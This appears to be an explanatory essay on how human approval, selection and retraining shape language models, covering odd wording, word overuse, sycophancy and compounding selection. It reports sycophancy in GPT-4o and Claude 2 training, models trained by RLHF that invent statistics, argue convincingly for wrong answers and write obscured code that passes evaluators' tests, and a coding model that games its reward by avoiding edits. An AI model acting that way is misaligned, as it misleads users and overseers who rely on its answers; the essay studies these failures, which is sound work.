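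Recent frontier models also depart from familiar phrasing. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, compared nine frontier and near-frontier models with human writing. All nine used more word pairs that never occurred in a large reference collection. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites". Most also used longer stacks of nouns in conversation. A model can repeat unfamiliar wording too, as when Claude Opus 5 used the odd phrase "verified red" four times in one coding session.

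Clark and colleagues translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back to check whether the subject matter required such language. The sentences generally came back in more ordinary English with much the same meaning, so the models could have used easier wording. In the OLMo family, the effects were larger in the chat model than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model.

Clark and colleagues suspect that this was caused by training on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and nobody has to find the text readable, rather than by human reviewers. To test part of this idea, they trained a small model to describe events in sentences, with a penalty for length. When no other constraint applied, the model left out the optional word "that" more than 98% of the time, and the omission spread to kinds of sentence it hadn't trained on. The experiment shows that a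 length penalty can make language denser, but not that one did so in frontier models. The trend may be reversing, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty.

People who prefer familiar text should reject much of this wording. If typicality bias shaped these models at all, another part of their training must have outweighed it for these features.

### Did human feedback produce "delve"?

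Chatbots became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", and many people blamed the raters. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in medical abstracts since 2020 and ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They found no sign that the words were unusually common in likely training data or in any particular variety of English.

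They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Overall, participants showed no significant preference, but they disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated it with AI. The method may also have hidden a real preference, because the researchers had made ChatGPT insert the words even where they didn't fit.

In a better-designed follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. These increases can't be attributed to human feedback alone, because the tuned version had also undergone supervised fine-tuning.

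To test people's preferences, the researchers had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to approximate the workforce AI companies often hire. After they removed careless responses, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the version with more of the overused words.

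The evidence for this preference is weaker than the highly significant result Juzek and Ward report. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made many choices. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, and gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. They test whether that figure differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. It is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

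Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the overuse. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 gives odds of 1.10. Reinforcement learning with $\beta$ at 0.1 would turn this into a factor of 2.6, but "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Either training moved the model much further than that, or a reward model exaggerated the preference, or something else contributed.

The overuse extends beyond English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports 5,180 uses of "emphasize" in model-written English news text and 16 in the human text. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), models overuse a verb with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. Models could be learning the habit from English tuning data and carrying it into other languages, but these findings don't show whether human choices started it.

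Evidence about stock constructions is even thinner. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that human feedback is probably the main reason models overuse the "not X but Y" pattern, but acknowledges inferring this from the studies of single words. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that commercial models used a Mandarin version of the pattern 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human text. Ten of twelve open checkpoints, which included fine-tuned models, used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always produce the overuse.

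### Two kinds of familiar phrasing

Typicality bias and the explanation for "delve" make different claims about what raters like. Typicality bias is a preference for text to which the base model already assigned high probability. "Nuanced" was rare in the base model's text, so a rater who liked it would be favouring less typical text. Both preferences could exist at once if raters like ordinary sentences with a few impressive words.

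The difference has become harder to measure because people now pick up words from models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. A rater today may find these words familiar only because of chatbots, which could make the words more acceptable or make the rater suspect machine writing. In the follow-up by Juzek and Ward, people chose the version with more overused words 54.5% of the time when it didn't include "nuanced", but only 46.6% when it did.

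Base models learn the same words if their training text is recent enough to include chatbot output. Such a model assigns high probability to phrases that earlier chatbots made popular, just as it does to phrases that people have used for decades. Researchers could separate these two kinds of phrase by scoring each answer with two base models, one trained only on text from before ChatGPT and one trained on recent text. If raters favour phrases that are probable only under the newer model, they are responding to language that chatbots helped to spread.

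## Does approval on the spot show that an answer was good?

Approval is usually some evidence of quality, but it reflects only what a reviewer can learn before deciding. A reviewer sees an answer's tone, length and wording immediately. It may take hours or months to learn that the advice failed, that the program crashes on unusual input or that a quoted source doesn't exist. By then, developers may already have used the answer to train the next model.

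The trait-shift formula can express this limit. Let $V$ be everything the reviewer can see or check before deciding, and $Q$ the quality that becomes known later. If the decision depends only on $V$ and chance, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,Q)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(a,\,E[Q\mid V]\big).$$

Filtering raises quality only as far as the features a reviewer can see predict it. Suppose 80% of a generator's answers that cite a source are right, compared with 50% of those that don't. A reviewer who prefers answers with sources will raise the accuracy of the accepted set. But a generator may learn to add sources more easily than it learns to be right, and once every answer cites something, that preference no longer filters anything out.

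People are much better at telling good advisers from bad ones once they learn how the advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants worked with a helpful or an unhelpful assistant, either through hints or in conversation. Those who received feedback rated the helpful assistant as more reliable and less often mistaken than the unhelpful one, and their reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%. Without feedback, people's ratings of helpful and unhelpful hints didn't differ significantly on any measure.

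### Agreement with the user

People easily notice agreement and enjoy it, so sycophancy is an obvious trait for a filter to favour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a regression used those comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. It predicted 71.3% of held-out pairs correctly, which made it about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

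Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether an answer was chosen, though not always the strongest. The preference was mild, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Detail probably accounts for some of that gap, because the bare corrections explained nothing. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored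 the answer that agreed with the user higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold these misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show how hard it is to tell a good argument for a falsehood from one for the truth, rather than how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

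Selection with this reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced how often the answers adopted a user's wrong guess or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the poem mistakes became more common, and so did feedback that praised work because the user liked it. A filter that somewhat favors agreement can still improve a generator that is more sycophantic than the filter, but it leaves more sycophancy than a better filter would. When Sharma and colleagues prompted a generator to be sycophantic and picked from 4,096 answers on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%.

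Different groups of people prefer different answers. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, while annotators in the Community Alignment dataset disliked them. Among those annotators, optimistic framing without criticism raised an answer's win rate by 12 points.

Sycophancy may not begin with human choices, either. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint with further training did so at times. Some of those checkpoints had been through only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the only source.

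Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how people rate assistants that differ in how readily they agree. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable and one to be extremely agreeable, while the fourth was given only the task. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the version given only the task and 8.7% for the extremely agreeable one. About 400 people then used the assistants, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written.

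Participants found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. Filtering on these ratings would select against the assistant that best resisted pressure. But the policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, had no right answer, so participants had little chance to benefit from the assistant's accuracy. Extra flattery didn't raise ratings significantly above the ordinary assistant's, possibly because the ordinary one was already agreeable enough for most people.

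### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

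Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy as the problem. The evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares their reactions, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with these users and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

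The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs data because both recorded immediate approval. If people like agreement, answers that agree with them get a higher reward during training and then a higher score in the test.

This case is the best public evidence that approval data can make a widely used model more sycophantic. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that reward caused. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

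### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately. In one task, the model answered a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The researchers got the correct answers to the questions from readers who had no time limit, and checked the programs with a full set of tests.

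The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on good examples and then trained them by reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and one on LMArena votes. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

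People then evaluated outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
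| Questions: judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions: LMArena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after, so the rise comes from more convincing errors. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random between the two options.

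Besides the confident tone that hides errors from reviewers, Wen and colleagues found other ways the outputs misled people. The trained models invented statistics and quotations that evaluators believed, and argued for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

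When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small, and the programming reward only imitated human judgment. The researchers didn't test a generator trained only to imitate approved answers. Its examples would include too many persuasive errors, but its training wouldn't push it to invent more persuasive ones.

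### Help that feels unhelpful

People can also undervalue something that works. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them plan before it drafted anything, first in a panel for the reader, the message and the goal, then in another for the structure and the points to cover. The rest used the same assistant without the panels, and everyone wrote the second brief without them.

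A language model graded the 594 briefs, without their formatting, from 1 to 4 on each of seven criteria. Planning raised the average grade by 0.089 points on the first brief, or about 0.29 standard deviations. On the second brief, people who had used the panels earlier still scored 0.070 points higher. Human raters graded a sample of 107 briefs with the formatting left in and found a larger advantage on both briefs.

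Yet people who used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported more mental effort. Three days later, 65% of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only about half of the participants returned for this test, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The low ratings were partly reasonable, because the panels added more than 11 minutes to the first brief, a lot for a small gain in quality. But participants gave their ratings straight after that brief, before they could know that the benefit would carry over to the second, which took both groups just under 11 minutes. They also couldn't compare results, because each had used only one version. A developer who relied on these ratings to choose an assistant would drop the one that produced better work.

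Kewenig and colleagues cite similar gaps elsewhere. In one study, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people wrote about gratitude with prompts from an AI, and the share of prompts they liked didn't significantly predict changes in their life satisfaction or mood. This is weak evidence that approval and outcome are unrelated, because only 110 people rated prompts and they liked nearly 90% of them.

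### Votes against refusals

A vote can also reward an answer that satisfies the user at someone else's expense. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found on the site. Voting against a needless refusal would be sensible, but in the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer had rightly refused a toxic request. People overwhelmingly chose the other answer, which was often unsafe.

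Unlike LMArena's voters, HH-RLHF's paid annotators penalized answers that went along with a violent or illegal request, lowering their win rate by 14 points. LMArena's voters write the requests themselves, and someone who asks for something harmful will usually prefer the answer that provides it.

A reward model can learn this preference. Movva and colleagues trained a small one on LMArena votes, and it picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, compared with 25% for random guessing. Relabelling some of the votes largely fixed this. Asking users for their opinion later would not fix it, because a user may be just as pleased a year later and any harm falls on people who had no vote.

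### Accepting a code suggestion

Code editors record the simplest accept-or-reject choices. The editor suggests the next few characters or lines, and the programmer either presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company Cursor trains its suggestion model, Tab, on these choices. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

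In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model therefore does best to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had earlier used a separate filter for this. A programmer who examined the filter in 2022 found that it scored each situation on 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%.

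After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the gain came from interrupting people less, which is useful but doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

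A model can have a high acceptance rate and still save programmers less time than it could. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the model would hide a suggestion with a 20% chance of saving someone ten minutes and show one that almost certainly saves a single keystroke. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size. Programmers may also accept code and then delete it, perhaps because accepting it is the quickest way to read it properly.

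Measuring what people keep helps with both problems. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters. Counting characters gives credit for longer suggestions, and counting only retained characters excludes code people quickly deleted. For Composer, a model that makes larger edits, Cursor reports that after training on real use, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

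These measures can go wrong too. AI Beat (2026) gives a second-hand account of this happening in Cursor's training. The reward penalised unwanted edits, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it never wrote couldn't be penalised. Cursor noticed that the model was editing much less and changed the reward.

Catching such a problem requires a measure other than the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to build an open-source version of Cursor's system. Its pipeline trains a model on acceptance, then releases it if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. A model that had learned to win acceptance without becoming more useful would pass that test, as the GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's.

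### What immediate approval gets right

On-the-spot approval provides far more data than any other human signal. Users of Cursor's Tab make so many choices that Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours. For some requests, such as a joke or a friendlier version of an email, the user's reaction is also close to the goal itself.

Approval also often tracks the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer in conversation and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one, even though these participants got no feedback. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Problems start when a developer trains a model heavily on approval.

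### Waiting, checking longer and asking experts

Judging an answer later helps only if the person has learned more about its quality by then. A bug may show up within a week, but someone who believed a false claim about history may never find out, and would then report the same satisfaction a year later. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction would therefore be better at catching flattery that users grow tired of than errors that nobody discovers.

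Outcomes are also hard to trace to a single answer. Code can survive because nobody has looked at it, or be removed because the project changed direction. Nobody learns how rejected suggestions would have turned out, so outcome data can reveal when people were wrong to accept a suggestion but not when they were wrong to reject one. Many outcomes are also never recorded. In the study by Kewenig and colleagues, half of the participants didn't return after three days.

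Outcomes that take a month to measure are also harder to use in Cursor's kind of training, because its formula is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, and Cursor could replace that version many times in a month. Old data is less of a problem for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, since a program that has worked for a month is still a good example to imitate.

More time should help reviewers who run out of it, but two findings from Wen and colleagues give reasons for caution. People without a time limit made the judgments behind the team's first reward model, yet training on it still raised by 24 points the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. The programming evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. Extra time probably helps more when reviewers also have something new to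 check against, such as a source or a test written by someone else.

Experts are too slow to filter millions of answers, but they can examine a sample. In the GPT-4o case, the testers' vague unease was a better guide than the A/B test. However, Wen and colleagues warn that a persuasive model may also mislead developers who spot-check it. An expert who only reads the answers can be misled in much the same way as any other reviewer.

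Reading what users write is an easier addition. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length weighed heavily in people's judgments of answers, although it was not included in the survey of their priorities. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, while their ranking of priorities added nothing detectable. Comments like these can explain why someone approved of an answer, but they come too early to show whether the answer worked.

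It is probably most practical to keep training on immediate approval and use a slower measure only to decide whether to release the trained model. The slower measure can then cover a few thousand cases instead of millions. It also stays informative for longer, because the generator never trains on it directly.

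## What happens when selection and retraining are repeated?

A developer who has trained a generator on accepted answers can filter that generator's answers and train again on the ones that pass. Meta did this for six rounds with Llama 3. If the filter's preferences stay the same, their effects compound, so a preference too mild to matter in one round can eventually determine most of what the model writes.

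### Ten rounds with four kinds of answer

In the four-cell example, reviewers accepted 80% of right, confident answers, 60% of right, hedged ones, 40% of wrong, confident ones and 10% of wrong, hedged ones. Suppose these rates never change and each new generator imitates its accepted set perfectly. Each round then multiplies each kind's share by its acceptance rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Since the four kinds started equally common, each one's share after $t$ rounds is proportional to its acceptance rate to the power $t$.

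| Rounds completed | Right | Confident | Share of new candidates that reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 1 | 74% | 63% | 62% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 98% | 81% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 95% | 79% |

Accuracy improves fastest at the start. The fourth round is the first in which the share of confident answers rises more than the share of correct ones, by 4.4 points compared with 3.6. By then more than nine in ten candidates are correct, so reviewers have few errors left to reject, and most of the remaining selection is for tone.

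The acceptance rate rises from 71% after three rounds to 79% after ten, mostly because the tone of the outputs becomes more confident. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would miss this and see what looks like steady progress.

The long-run result depends on what reviewers prefer among right answers. Suppose they accepted 80% of right answers in either tone, and a confident tone made only wrong answers more likely to be accepted. The share of confident answers would rise to 57% after one round, then fall back towards 50% as the wrong answers disappeared. If reviewers instead preferred one kind of right answer over another, its share would keep growing with each round.

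### The general model

Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any fixed preference. They describe people's preferences by a reward $r(x)$, and each round has three steps:

1. The current generator, $p_t$, produces $K$ candidates.
2. A user picks one. The chance of picking candidate $x_k$ is
$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}.$$
3. The developer trains the next generator on the picked candidates. If it fits them perfectly, its distribution is
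$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;E\!\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_j)}}\right],$$
where the average is over the $K-1$ rival candidates.

The quantity in brackets is always less than $K$, so no output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round. As $K$ grows, the formula approaches

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

A yes-or-no filter whose acceptance chance is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$ has exactly this effect. In the four-cell example, $e^{r}$ is simply the acceptance chance.

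Ferbach and colleagues then show that the average of $e^{r}$ rises every round by an amount that depends on its variance:

$$E_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;E_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first generator can reach. This follows the same logic as the trait shift. If the trait is the acceptance chance itself, its covariance with acceptance is its own variance. The average therefore keeps rising for as long as some candidates please people more than others, and the variance shrinks towards zero.

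If the first generator gives some probability to outputs with the highest reward, repeated selection converges on those outputs alone, eliminating even outputs that people like almost as much. The remaining outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another, so variety that doesn't affect the reward survives.

### Repeated imitation can match reinforcement learning

With many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds,

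$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

Reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model has the solution $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, again up to rescaling. This is identical to the result of $t$ rounds of selection and retraining when $\beta=1/t$, so ten rounds of imitating people's picks have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.1. The repeated rounds don't require anyone to write down a reward or train a reward model.

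Imitation is therefore less reassuring for a developer when it is repeated. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reinforcement learning would turn the HelpSteer preference for typical text from odds of 1.42 into a factor of 33, as would ten rounds of imitation. With only two candidates to choose between, the factor per round is about 1.19, so the same change takes roughly twice as many rounds.

Best-of-$n$ compounds even faster. If $F(x)$ is the share of candidates that score below $x$, the share of winners that score below $x$ is $F(x)^n$. If the retrained model imitates the winners perfectly, the next round's candidates have the same score distribution as those winners, so after $t$ rounds the share is $F(x)^{n^t}$. Three rounds of best-of-10 therefore select as strongly as one round of best-of-1,000, and six rounds as strongly as one round of best-of-1,000,000.

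In the experiments on flawed reward models, accuracy on school math had fallen well below its peak by the time the reward model chose among 512 attempts. A developer who never draws more than 30 attempts per round could apply that much selection by repeating selection and retraining. Selection won't compound this quickly in real training, because generators imitate the selected attempts imperfectly and a developer can retrain the reward model between rounds.

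### Images that a classifier found easy

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. They trained an image generator on it, then repeatedly generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the generator on those. An image classifier took the place of human users. When the reward was the classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the generated images within ten rounds.

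In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the class proportions became increasingly unequal, with similar results in three separate runs. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so selecting for confidence also selected for those classes. Meanwhile, a measure of how realistic the images looked improved, so a developer checking only image quality could have missed the loss of variety. Human reviewers might have a similar effect if good answers are easier to recognise on some subjects than on others.

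When real images made up two thirds of the training data in each round, the classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward still rose before levelling off.

The proofs about selection rest on the strong assumptions that preferences never change and that each generator exactly reproduces the distribution of its training data. The experiments used images, with a classifier as the judge. The results show what repeated selection can produce, but not how quickly it would happen in a language model.

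### What reference data prevents and what it costs

Reference data can be human-made examples or outputs from the original model. Let $\lambda$ be the amount of accepted data for each unit of reference data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if $\lambda<1/(K-1)$ and training starts from the reference distribution, no output ever becomes more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda(K-1)}$$

times as common as it is in the reference data. Suppose users choose among four candidates and 10% of the training data consists of their picks. Then $\lambda$ is $1/9$, and no output can become more than 1.5 times as common, however many rounds follow.

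The condition is strict because it requires accepted data to stay below $1/K$ of the mix. With four candidates the limit is 25%, and with 30 it is about 3%. Reference data can still help when accepted data exceeds the limit, but the theorem no longer quantifies the benefit.

Reference data also limits the improvements the developer wants. Suppose, in the four-cell example, half of each round's training data comes from the original generator and half from newly accepted answers. The model's answers settle at 67% right and 60% confident, which is less accurate than after a single round of selection without mixing.

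Better reference data avoids most of this problem. If the reference answers are all correct and half of them are confident, the same procedure settles with 100% of answers correct and 57% confident. The reference data therefore needs to be strong on the trait the developer wants and balanced on the trait that might drift. Mixing in the original model's outputs limits drift, but it also reintroduces that model's mistakes each round.

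### When reviewers disagree

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to raters who differ from one another and make errors, and finds that the average of $e^{r}$ still rises. A rising average does not establish whether the outputs favoured by a minority of raters survive.

Repeated selection and retraining can preserve variety, according to *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's setup, one of two preferences is drawn at random for each choice. If the preferences are distinct enough and there are many candidates to choose from, the retrained model keeps producing the outputs each preference favours, in proportions close to how often each preference is used.

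Their CIFAR-10 experiments show how easily variety is lost. They measured the variety of classes by entropy, which is 2.30 when all ten are equally common. After repeated selection, entropy was 0.03 with a single preference, 1.10 with two equally weighted preferences and 1.69 with five. But when one preference decided 70% of the choices and another decided 30%, entropy was 0.04, almost as low as with a single preference.

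A style that only a minority prefers is less likely to survive when people choose among few candidates, because sometimes none of the candidates has it. An estimated 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. Suppose half of the answers are in paragraphs at first, a randomly chosen annotator makes each choice, and everyone picks the layout they prefer whenever it is available. With two candidates per choice, the share of answers in paragraphs falls to 34% after one round, 20% after two and 10% after three, and keeps falling towards zero.

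More candidates can prevent this. When paragraphs are rare, the chance that at least one of $K$ candidates uses them is about $K$ times their share, and 18% of annotators will pick that candidate. Paragraphs therefore survive only if $0.18K$ is greater than 1, which requires at least six candidates. Many developers use pairwise comparisons, which have only two candidates, so paragraphs would die out there.

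### When some reviewers are malicious

A company could pay people to pick bad outputs on a rival's service and so spoil the rival's training data. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, model this by letting a fraction $\phi$ of choices follow a different reward, $\tilde r$. With many candidates, their formula for the next generator implies that the honest users' average of $e^{r}$ changes in one round by

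$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{E[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{E[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

The first term is never negative, so attackers make the model worse only if their preferences conflict with those of honest users strongly enough to outweigh it. The formula also covers reviewers who are merely careless. A reviewer who always picks the longest answer still improves the model if longer answers tend to be better, though less than a careful reviewer would.

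Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. They argue that the guaranteed minimum reward falls below the real data's own level when the covariance is negative. This doesn't show that every such attack would succeed.

Harm can also arise without malice. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that train on each other's outputs. If a model trains only on its own outputs and real data, adding more human-selected data brings it closer to its users' preferences in the long run. With two linked models, adding more can instead move a model away from those preferences, because a change in one model alters the other's training data, and therefore the outputs that the first model later trains on.

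### When preferences follow the model

People may come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the theory by moving people's preferences a little towards the model's average output after each round. Without reference data, the model can end up producing only one output, which people prefer to everything else. Any output can become this end point, and one with a large enough early advantage will. With enough reference data, there is only one end point, and the starting preferences don't affect it.

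In a CIFAR-10 experiment, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share from about 10% to more than 95% over 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats made cats dominant instead. When real images made up 90% of the training data, both runs stayed close to an even mix of classes.

These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. They mainly show that different preferences lead to different results. A run in which preferences moved 30% of the way is a better test. In that run, the preference for aeroplanes weakened at first, because the model was still producing a mixture, then recovered as aeroplanes became more common, so drift slowed the takeover but didn't prevent it.

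The theorem also sets a far stricter limit than the experiment needed. With the settings that Wei and colleagues used, it guarantees a single end point only if accepted outputs make up fewer than one in ten billion training examples, although one in ten was few enough in the experiment. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes the worst case.

Their method for choosing reference data is more practical. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and assigned these classes a high collection cost. When an even mix of all ten classes supplied half of the training data, the four classes each made up only 5.9% to 7.7% of the output. A mix made up almost entirely of the four classes kept each of them above 8% while supplying only a third of the training data. An even mix also met the target when it supplied 80% of the training data, but it cost about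 50% more.

### Language models over several rounds

In experiments with language models, programs have selected the training data, so these studies can test how the effects of selection compound but not what people would select for.

Wei and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-2, a small early language model, and four categories of news. Each round, GPT-2 wrote 5,000 texts, and a program that initially favored sports selected 2,500 of them for training. After ten rounds, more than 90% of the texts were about sports. Including real news articles in the training data again limited this shift, but GPT-2 reproduced their mix of categories poorly, even when it trained only on real articles split evenly among the four. Adding more real articles can't fix a shortfall that comes from poor imitation. World news made up a quarter of the real articles but only about 12% of the output, whether real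 articles supplied half or 90% of the training examples.

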